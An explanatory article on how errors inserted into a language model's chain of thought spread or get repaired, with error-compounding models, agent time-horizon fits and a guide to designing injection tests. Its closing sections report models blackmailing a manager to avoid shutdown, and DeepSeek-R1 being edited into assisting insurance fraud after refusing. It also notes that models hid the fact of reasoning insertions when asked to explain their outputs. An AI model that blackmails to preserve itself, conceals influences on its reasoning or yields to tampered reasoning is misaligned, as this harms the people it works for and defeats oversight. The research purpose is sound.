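# How errors injected into a chain of thought propagate or get corrected

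## What it means to put an error into a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. It is made up of steps, each of which may be a line, a sentence or a single calculation. On an arithmetic problem, most steps use a result from an earlier step. If one step is wrong, later steps may carry the mistake through to the answer, the model may correct it, or the model may reach the right answer as if the wrong step were not there. To find out which of these happens, and when, researchers insert wrong steps into the chain and let the model continue. The results matter to developers because models in everyday use now take in a good deal of text mid-reasoning that they did not write.

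### How a written step affects the next one

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, and once "all" has been added, the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. Each token therefore depends on all the text before it, including the user's question and the model's own earlier output. Tokens stay in the text once the model has produced them, so the model can only take back a step by writing more.

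A model's dependence on its chain of thought comes partly from its architecture, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information for each token upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges near the top cannot get back to the bottom, where further work on it could start, unless the model writes it down as a token and takes that token in as input. A long enough series of dependent calculations therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory, so a wrong number in the text is also wrong in that memory. But a model can often do short calculations inside the network regardless of what the chain contains, and in those cases a written step may have little effect on the answer.

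*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that inserting text into reasoning models' chains of thought changed their outputs. When asked to explain the change, the models failed to acknowledge the insertion in over 90% of the cases with extreme hints.

At first, users got ordinary models to write a chain of thought by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A reasoning model writes a long chain unprompted because its developers trained it to, either through reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that turn out well, or by having it imitate another model that learned this way. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) defines reasoning models in these terms. Korbak and colleagues point out that such training mostly rewards the final answer and does not directly supervise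 the chain. The model can therefore pick up any writing habit that leads to more right answers, such as checking earlier steps.

### One wrong sum

Mark has 14 buttons. A friend gives him three times as many, and another friend then takes half of what he has. How many does Mark end up with? The correct chain runs 14 × 3 = 42, then 42 + 14 = 56, then 56 ÷ 2 = 28. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) changed the second step to 42 + 14 = 54, deleted everything after it, and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, finish the solution. It halved 54 and answered 27.

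The 54 is an injected error, a wrong or irrelevant step that someone other than the model placed in the chain. If GPT-4o mini had written 54 unaided, it would have been a natural error. The two can look identical, but a model that writes 54 by itself has shown that it sometimes gets this sum wrong, whereas a tester usually injects the error into a problem that the model can solve. Models may therefore recover more easily from injected errors.

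Injected text may also differ from what the model would have written. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that went against the preferences of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether it favoured independent or blockbuster games, and then asked it whether the text was its own. It identified 9–35% of the insertions, depending on the method, with no false alarms.

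These experiments usually use prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's own turn so that it continues from there. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the input consists of the question, then a marker that opens the reasoning, then the erroneous steps. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the final answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish three versions. In the buttons problem, a tester could put the 54 into the reasoning and break off mid-sentence, put it into the first 25 words or so of the visible answer, or fabricate a complete earlier reply that contains it and then have the user ask for a final answer.

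According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error when a request prefills the last assistant turn, though developers can still add assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

### Three ways the model can continue

The continuation is whatever the model writes after the corrupted step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sort continuations into three kinds, which in the buttons problem could look like this:

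| Outcome | Continuation after "42 + 14 = 54" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Half of 54 is 27, so Mark keeps 27 buttons. | 27 (wrong) |
| Explicit correction | Wait, 42 + 14 is 56, not 54. Half of 56 is 28. | 28 (right) |
| Silent bypass | Mark has 14 + 42 = 56 buttons and gives away half, which leaves 28. | 28 (right) |

In propagation, the continuation uses the wrong step and reaches a wrong answer. In explicit correction, it states that the step is wrong and repairs it. In silent bypass, it reaches the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. The last two both count as recovery. Jia and Mu collected 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, on school mathematics, general knowledge and harder reasoning puzzles. About 28% propagated the error, and nearly all the rest recovered.

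Real continuations do not always fit these labels. A wrong answer alone does not establish propagation, because a continuation that ends in 31 buttons may have made a separate error. Recoveries can also be hard to classify. In another problem that Aravindan and Kejriwal used, the corrupted chain contains 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recomputed 33 and added a note calling the 89 a typo, which is clearly an explicit correction. Mistral Large first proposed to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, then recomputed 33 without mentioning the 89. Strictly, that is a silent bypass, despite the proposed review.

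### Why recovery is possible at all

The question is still in the context, a few lines above the corrupted 54, and the model can draw on it for every new token. At any point it can redo the calculation from the 14 buttons and the "three times as many". Without the question, the model would have only the corrupted step to go on, and 27 would be the only sensible answer.

How hard the error is to find depends on how the tester made it. The step 42 + 14 = 54 can be seen to be false on its own. If the step were "Mark now has 54 buttons" instead, checking it would require the 42 from the line above and the 14 from the question. The tester could also change the first step, so that the friend gives 40 buttons and the next step is 40 + 14 = 54. The addition is then correct, and the error can be found only by comparing the chain with the question. If the question is rewritten to match, the chain no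 longer contains an error, because the model is solving a different problem.

A model can catch an error by rereading the question only if the question contains the information needed to check it, as it does in the buttons problem. If a model looks up a ticket price and gets $540 when the true price is $560, it needs a second lookup or some other source to find the mistake. Recovery rates on arithmetic problems, which are common in these experiments, may therefore overestimate how often models recover from errors in tasks that depend on looked-up facts.

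### Where wrong steps come from

Models make plenty of errors without anyone injecting them. For *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), researchers read the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on puzzles that ask for a path through a network. In 15 of 20 samples in which R1 failed to find a path, it had left out a necessary link that it had stated earlier. It then reasoned correctly, but along the wrong branch. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a much smaller model on competition mathematics. Errors often began early and spread through steps that made sense locally, though the model could sometimes still recover from the same point.

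Jia and Mu list the main ways that other wrong steps come from outside the model. A tool can return a bad value, such as when a script reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet. A search can bring in a document with a false statement, which the model then copies into its reasoning. When several agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) share a job, one may build on another's chain, including its mistakes.

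Developers edit chains of thought too. Wang and colleagues note that some safety protocols edit, replace or resample the output of an untrusted model. A developer may also want to resume a response that broke off. Such edits are getting harder on some systems. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes a check on whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced that block. If something has, the system can reject the request or drop the block.

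Tampering is any change that someone other than the model makes to a chain of thought, whether for a test or an attack. Attackers can plant false statements in a web page or an email that the model will process. If they control the request, they can also prefill the model's turn.

### Snowballing and what came after

Much of the early thinking about how mistakes spread comes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorization 13 × 745 = 9677. In fact, 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

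The researchers built three sets of 500 yes/no questions, on prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly and GPT-4 17%. Both models nearly always answered yes or no before showing any working, then justified the answer. The researchers then showed each model the false claims from its own justifications in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers called this pattern snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model into further mistakes that it would not otherwise make.

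A weakness of the design is that every question in a set had the same right answer. A model biased towards "no" could fail on the primes and still pass the check on their factors. The senator and flight questions are safer evidence because the model had to change from a wrong "yes" to a correct "no".

Zhang and colleagues argued that the opening yes or no was often wrong because the questions needed more sequential calculation than a model can do in producing a single token. They argued that the models then defended the wrong answer because training had taught them to continue a text consistently. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the errors on senators and cut them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But about 95% of the remaining failures contained snowballed claims, now inside the chain of thought. Making the choice of tokens more random did not help.

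All this led people to expect that a model would usually not correct a wrong step once it was in the text. It also gave researchers a reason to test this directly, as Lanham and colleagues did the same year by inserting mistakes into chains of thought. As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggested training on examples of backtracking, which show a wrong solution, then an admission of the error, then a correct solution.

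Reasoning models handle errors better than earlier models did. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, describes the model as learning through reinforcement learning to recognise and correct its mistakes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent in the output of R1-Zero, a companion to R1, during training. Von Recum and colleagues found that GPT-4 located the first wrong step in 44% of multistep arithmetic chains, while OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 did so in 91%. They also disrupted the chains of nine reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved, and in most conditions the models nearly always recovered.

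Snowballing still occurs, at least in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that an unsupported claim raised the chance that the next claim would also be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model of Alibaba's Qwen3 family and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model was still more accurate after both supported and unsupported claims. After a supported claim, the next was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these shares by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model lost more of its accuracy after a mistake.

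## Estimating how errors build up over many steps

The simplest estimate of how often a model gets a long chain right assumes that each step has the same probability p of being right, whatever happened before it, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probabilities then multiply, so all n steps are right with probability p^n. At p = 0.99, the model gets all three steps of the buttons problem right 97% of the time, but it gets every step of a 100-step chain right only 37% of the time.

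The same formula gives the length H at which success falls to some chosen level s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call H the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For s = 0.5, H is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore allows a chain about ten times as long, even though the improvement looks small on a test of single steps. Stricter targets allow far fewer steps. If the whole chain has to be right 99% of the time, it can have one step at 99% step accuracy and about ten at 99.9%.

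### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, a deep learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, used this decay to argue against autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time. In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defines e as the probability that any token takes the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix them. In his 2023 posts, reproduced on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce e but held that it cannot remove the problem.

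Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. But the argument doesn't need independence, because the probability that a whole chain is right always equals the product of each step's chance of being right given that all the earlier steps were. If that chance is 1 − e at every step, the product is (1 − e)^n. The argument therefore depends on the other two assumptions.

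Whether a model can recover depends partly on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a text can depart from the expected sequence of words and still make sense. A chain that writes 54 buttons and later changes it to 56 can also still end in a correct answer. If e excludes such mistakes, it may be far smaller than the rate at which models visibly go wrong. If e includes them, the assumption of no repair is false, since most of the continuations that Jia and Mu collected recovered. Long chains of thought also suggest that models repair mistakes, because without repair a model could get 90% of its 10,000-token chains right only if it made fewer than one error in about 95,000 tokens.

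The error rate is not constant either. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, adding one number per turn without writing any reasoning. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A constant error rate would produce that result only if accuracy were at most about 95% per turn, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy per turn fell during the run, partly because the models made more errors once their context contained earlier ones.

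Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found a different departure from the formula. They gave three reasoning models long, repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing lists, and found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in how the model attends to its context add up along the text, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate ν and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions it reduces to

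accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(νc²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose this curve and p^n both reach 50% at 69 steps. At 23 steps the new curve gives 99.8% and p^n gives 79%. At 690 steps they give 0.7% and 0.1%. A model that follows the new curve would look almost perfect on short tasks, then fail over a fairly narrow range of lengths. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of them well but failed completely on one.

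### Adding repair

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that allows recovery. In this model, the reasoning is either correct or in error at any point. Each step puts correct reasoning in error with probability e, the per-step error rate, and corrects reasoning that is in error with probability r, the repair rate. This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one.

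Let a(t) be the probability that the reasoning is right after t steps. It can be right one step later either because it was right and stayed right, or because it was in error and the model repaired it:

a(t + 1) = (1 − e) × a(t) + r × (1 − a(t)).

In the long run, a(t) settles at the value that another step leaves unchanged. Calling that value a, the equation becomes e × a = r × (1 − a), which gives a = r/(e + r). The distance from this value shrinks by a factor of 1 − e − r at every step. For a chain that starts out right,

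a(t) = r/(e + r) + (1 − e − r)^t × e/(e + r).

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula again. Even modest repair changes the outcome a great deal, as these figures for e = 0.01 show:

| Repair rate r | Right after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

At r = 0.1, the distance from the long-run value halves about every six steps, so the length of the chain hardly matters beyond a few dozen steps. The long-run value depends only on the ratio of r to e, so halving the error rate e helps as much as doubling the repair rate r. With e = 0.01, a chain is right 99% of the time in the long run only if r is 0.99, meaning the model fixes nearly every error at the next step.

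If a tester injects an error k steps before the end of a chain, the model also predicts that the chain will finish correct with probability r/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^k). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 40% with five steps left and 82% with twenty. Measuring recovery at several distances from the end shows whether a single repair rate fits. The fitted rate may still be too high for natural errors, which may be harder to repair than injected ones.

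A model can't repair some errors, such as a wrong ticket price that it has no way to check. Suppose that one error in ten is permanent, with e = 0.01 and, for the other errors, r = 0.1. The success rate then halves about every 750 steps instead of leveling off at 91%. Without any repair, it would halve every 69 steps. The decay is again exponential, as in LeCun's argument, but it is much slower and its rate depends mainly on the permanent errors.

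### Evidence for the two-state model

The best support for constant rates comes from a simpler setting than a chain of thought. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer questions and then revise their answers over five rounds. From a single round, the researchers estimated how often a model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one, which correspond to 1 − e and r. Curves based on these two numbers closely matched the accuracy in later rounds, and accuracy approached the predicted limit without passing it. Changing the starting accuracy did not change the limit.

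However, the model saw only its latest answer in each round, whereas a step in a chain of thought can depend on any earlier step. Yang and colleagues did not test that case and say their theory may not cover it.

Another approach lets both rates change from step to step. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a model to read a solution and estimate, at each step, the probability of a break (from right to wrong) and of a repair. When used to score partial solutions during a search for the best one, it outperformed an established scoring model by 5.6% on average. This suggests that repair is worth modelling, but it doesn't measure repair rates. The human labels in the training data stop at the first error, so the model had to learn about repairs mainly from whether the final answer was right.

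Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), also treats a chain of thought as a Markov chain with right and wrong states. But its central result ignores repair, because it counts an answer as correct only if every step was correct. It puts the probability of a wrong answer after n steps at no more than 1 − (1 − e)^n, where e is the error rate per step. When e = 0.05, that limit is 40% after 10 steps and 64% after 20. Guo reports that the formula was accurate to within 5% on artificial tasks, as long as n × e stayed below 1. But Guo built those tasks from steps that failed at a set rate, so close agreement was almost guaranteed. On natural tasks the curve had the right general shape, but its constants could be off by a factor of two or three. For a model that repairs errors, the formula is best read as a worst case.

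### What two fixed rates leave out

Some wrong steps do not matter. If a chain gets the colour of Mark's buttons wrong, the answer is still 28. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, build a reply to LeCun on this point. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections, and n − k others that the surrounding words largely determine:

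P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

They cite evidence that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If a 1,000-token text has 90 of these key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right, the whole text will be correct about 40% of the time. If every token had a 1% chance of error, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

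If key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the chance of success still falls exponentially, only more slowly. The reply works only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. Arbuzov and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and say that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

Problems also differ in difficulty, which can distort an estimate even when every problem has a constant error rate. Suppose a model gets steps right with probability 0.999 on half of its problems and 0.98 on the other half. After 500 steps it has solved about 61% of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones, or 30% overall. An estimate based on the average step accuracy, 0.9895, would be 0.5%. The failure rate appears to fall as chains get longer because the model fails most hard problems early, leaving mostly easy ones.

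Within a single problem, however, the error rate can rise. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao had Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, work through chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the last result by one number and added another. Zhao ran each of 100 problems eight times at 24 steps and eight times at 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. The model got all of those first 24 steps right in 697 of the 800 short runs but only 573 of the 800 long ones. The error rate also rose within the long runs, where the share still correct at step 48 was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the error rate from the first 24 steps had held.

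A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed an even larger gap between short and long tasks. In both models, the largest part of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A per-step error rate measured on short problems may therefore be too low for the same steps in a longer problem.

### Fitting a failure rate to agents' tasks

Researchers have also fitted these models to whole tasks carried out by agents. The research organisation METR tested agents on software and research tasks and recorded how long each task took a human. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent's success rate falls to 50%. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

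Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. This means that for each minute a task would take a human, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing. The model is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life. An exponential curve fitted METR's data about as well as the curve METR had used, with one parameter instead of two, though Ord did not compare them with a formal statistical test. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

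A constant hazard implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR found that it was about a fifth. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant hazard after seeing a new fit to the data that used a Weibull curve. In this curve, the probability of getting through t minutes is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every agent, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans.

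The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour has a 99% horizon of 52 seconds under a constant hazard, but about 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. He concludes that these horizons are very uncertain.

The new fit does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, so a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same decline, as Ord noted in 2025. Zhao proves that such a curve is compatible with a constant or even rising hazard within each task.

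Running each task several times gives some of the missing information, because runs on the same task succeed or fail together more often if tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard is constant, requiring all four of four runs to succeed is like making the task four times as long, so the 50% horizon should shrink fourfold. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to k ≈ 1.6, meaning the hazard rises within a task.

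That estimate assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. The assumption did not hold in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, and final outcomes alone can't show whether it holds for METR's tasks. To check, researchers would have to use tasks with comparable openings and record whether each run was still on track at fixed points.

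## Designing an injection test and checking that it is valid

When an agent fails a long task, the outcome does not show where its reasoning went wrong. An injection test, such as the one on the buttons problem, inserts a known error at a known place. It then measures the recovery rate, which is the share of continuations that still reach the right answer. This rate depends heavily on how the tester chooses the problems, writes the error and restarts the model, so two published rates may not be comparable.

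### The first version of the test

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of this kind for another purpose, to find out whether a model uses its written reasoning or would have given the same answer without it. If a mistake in the chain changes the answer, the model is probably using the chain.

The researchers sampled 100 chains of thought per question from an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged only four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant model wrote the rest of the chain from there. The researchers then asked it for the most likely answer in a new turn. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The second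 model changed the 24% to 20%. The assistant model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

For each set of questions, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the mistake, then measured the area above the curve. This area is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over positions. It was 0.52 for algebra problems, 0.31 for logic puzzles and 0.07 for easy school science. Without a chain of thought, the model got 96% of the easy science questions right but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the chain far more in algebra. The logic puzzles fit this pattern less well because a chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet mistakes changed nearly a third of the answers.

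The test has several weaknesses as a measure of recovery. It compares the new answer with the model's original answer, even if the original was wrong. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to a fifth may not have. Because the model samples its tokens at random, some answers would also have changed by chance, and the test includes no fresh continuations from an unaltered chain to measure how many. Finally, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the chain or that it found and fixed the mistake.

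### Choosing the problems

Testers now usually keep only problems the model solves unaided. Otherwise, a wrong answer after the injection may be one the model would have given anyway. Von Recum and colleagues started with about 150,000 olympiad problems and ended with 600 that all nine of their models had solved. They also limited how many problems could share the same answer. Before that, the 20 most common answers accounted for more than half of the total, so a model could have appeared to recover by guessing a common one.

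A shared set of problems lets the tester compare models directly, but it can include only problems that the weakest model can solve. One of the nine models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so every problem in the set was easy enough for a very small model. Jia and Mu filtered the problems separately for each model, which keeps harder problems for stronger models but means that different models are tested on different problems.

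One right answer is weak evidence that a model can reliably solve a problem. Suppose a model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, and the tester keeps every problem the model solves on one attempt. If the model tried the kept problems again with no error injected, it would get about 79% right. Solving each problem several times beforehand reduces this effect, and an unaltered control measures what remains.

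### Splitting the chain and choosing a position

Lanham and colleagues treated each sentence as a step, which suits short chains. Reasoning models usually separate their steps with blank lines, so von Recum and colleagues split the chains there. This split is easy to automate, but one block can contain several calculations, which makes the error's location less exact.

The tester then decides how far into the chain to place the error. Von Recum and colleagues used five positions, from 10% to 90% of the chain's length in characters, and Jia and Mu used 25%, 50% and 75%. Percentages let the tester pool chains of different lengths, but they don't show how much reasoning is left. At the 90% mark, a 500-word chain has 50 words to go and a 10,000-word chain has 1,000. To estimate a repair rate per step, the tester should also record the number of steps before and after the error. Late in a chain,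 the model may already have written the final answer and can copy it.

### Writing the error

The simplest way to create an error is to apply a rule. On arithmetic problems, Jia and Mu changed a number, such as a 2 to a 7, or swapped an operator, such as a plus for a minus. On text questions they used five other methods, including confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one and reversing a conclusion. Rules are easy to apply and repeat, and the tester knows the correct step. But they can produce steps that no competent model would write, such as 40 − 7 = 89.

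A language model can write errors that fit the surrounding text better, but it may fail to write an error at all. Von Recum and colleagues give an example from a problem about a two-digit number, where putting a 5 in front of the number gives a result 12 less than nine times the number. The step they label as wrong is essentially that the new number is 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original. This step is correct, since the answer is 64 and 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. A model that continues from it to 64 has therefore not recovered from an error.

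Testers should check each injected step by recalculating it or having a person or another model judge it. They should also work out which answer the error leads to, which helps distinguish propagation from a separate mistake. If following the error still gives the right answer, testers should drop the problem, because the final answer can't show whether the model recovered.

The tester also has to choose whose chain to corrupt. Von Recum and colleagues had each model continue only from its own chain, so the injected text was the only unfamiliar part. Using one set of chains for every model takes less work and gives all the models the same errors, but most of them must also adapt to another model's style and method. To separate the effect of the error from the effect of the unfamiliar chain, the tester can have each model continue from the same chains without the error.

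### Cutting the chain and letting the model continue

Everything after the injected error has to be deleted. If the buttons chain still contained 56 ÷ 2 = 28 further down, the model could copy the answer without using or correcting the 54.

The model can then continue in place from the corrupted step, or answer in a new turn after seeing the corrupted reasoning. Jia and Mu argue for continuing in place, because in a new turn the model can solve the problem again from the question. A right answer would then show only that the model can solve the problem, which the tester already knew. Lanham and colleagues limited this risk by having the model finish the chain in place, then answer in a new turn without further reasoning.

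Testers who can't prefill a model's reasoning can still show it the altered reasoning in a new turn. *Process or Result?* (2025) did this, presenting the altered reasoning as the model's earlier thinking, and could therefore include OpenAI's closed models o1 and o3-mini. Recovery rates from such tests are not directly comparable with rates from tests in which the model continues the altered reasoning in place.

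The continuation should use the same sampling settings as the original chain and a generous length limit. Von Recum and colleagues found that some disruptions more than tripled the length of the reasoning. With a tight limit, such continuations would be cut off and counted as failures.

### Controls and measures

For the control, the tester cuts the original chain at the same point, leaves the last step correct and samples the same number of continuations. The accuracy loss is the control accuracy minus the accuracy after the injection. If the model gets 95% right in the control and 70% after the error, the loss is 25 percentage points.

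Part of that loss may come from the unfamiliar text itself, whether or not it is wrong. Researchers can estimate this part with a second control, which inserts a correct step from the same writer. Two of the edits that von Recum and colleagues used serve this purpose: a paraphrase of the whole chain so far, and one added step from another model. The paraphrase alone lowered accuracy. If a correct insertion lowers accuracy by 5 points and a false one lowers it by 25, about 20 points are due to the error itself.

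A model may recover in one continuation and fail in the next, so von Recum and colleagues sampled eight from each corrupted chain. They counted a chain as robust under three standards: at least one right answer, a majority (five or more), or all eight. The standard matters a great deal. If every continuation has the same chance of recovering, the results would be:

| Chance that one continuation recovers | At least one of 8 | At least 5 of 8 | All 8 |
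|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 81% | 6% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

A majority score can be near-perfect even when one continuation in ten goes wrong. The average over single continuations is the relevant score for a system that runs the model once. The "at least one" score suits a system that can generate several answers and reliably pick out the right one.

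Reporting all three scores also shows how failures are distributed across problems. If a model always recovers on 70% of the problems and never on the rest, all three scores are 70%. If it has a 70% chance of recovering on every problem, the scores are 99.99%, 81% and 6%. In the first case, running the model again doesn't help.

### How many problems to use

Suppose a tester runs one continuation on each of 200 problems and the model recovers on 70% of them. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±6 points at 95% confidence, so the true rate is probably between 64% and 76%. Halving the margin takes four times as many problems, or 800. If two models each recover about 70% of the time on separate sets of 200 problems, the margin on the difference between them is about ±9 points. Testing both models on the same problems usually narrows this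 margin.

This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If the model recovers on all 200 problems, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval has a lower limit of about 98%. Jia and Mu used the Wilson interval, as did Wang and colleagues.

Extra continuations on the same problem add less information than extra problems, because their outcomes tend to agree. With k problems, m continuations of each and a correlation ρ between continuations of the same problem, the margin is

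1.96 × √( p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / (km) ).

With 200 problems, eight continuations per problem and a recovery rate p of 70%, the margin of error is ±2.2 points if ρ = 0, ±4.8 if ρ = 0.5 and ±6.4 if ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of continuations would only reduce it to ±4.5. Jia and Mu calculate their intervals as if all continuations were independent, although up to 15 came from the same question, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

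The compute needed for an injection test grows quickly as conditions are added. Von Recum and colleagues tested seven kinds of edit at five positions, with eight continuations each, on 600 mathematics problems, for a total of 168,000 continuations per model.

### Text that the model would not have written

Even a carefully written error may be one the model would never have produced. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the text at that point, and off-policy if not. They argue that off-policy edits can make a step look less important than it is, because the model tends to ignore or overwrite text that does not fit. They propose resampling instead. The model writes many versions of the next sentence from the same point, the tester keeps one with the desired meaning, and the model continues from there.

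They compared the two approaches in a scenario in which a model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models respond by blackmailing him. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or from the same model in another context, barely changed the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences changed it much more and in some cases eliminated it. 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones.

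The resampled sentences may have worked better partly because they were more relevant. One handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while a resampled one, "However, that's speculative", came directly after a speculative idea about how to get a passcode. Careful writing might achieve some of the same effect. But when Macar and colleagues had an agent construct sentences using the model's own token probabilities, those sentences still worked less well than resampled ones.

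The pattern was different on mathematics problems, where 32.3% of the resampled sentences had no visible effect, compared with 9.2% of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Most injection tests use mathematics, where the objection to handwritten edits is weaker than the blackmail results suggest.

Off-policy text can also have large effects in decision-making tasks. A LessWrong post, *steering models by editing their chain of thought*, compares inserted text with resampling in five settings, including blackmail. Inserting instructions at random points generally worked best, and resampling did not work in any setting. Differences from the methods of Macar and colleagues could explain these results. Resampling in the post only removed certain phrases, such as "leverage", and the model usually expressed the same plan in other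 words. The insertions could be repeated through the chain, whereas Macar and colleagues tested one sentence at a time. In an insurance fraud example, DeepSeek-R1 overcame one edit in its later reasoning and still refused to help, but it complied after two edits.

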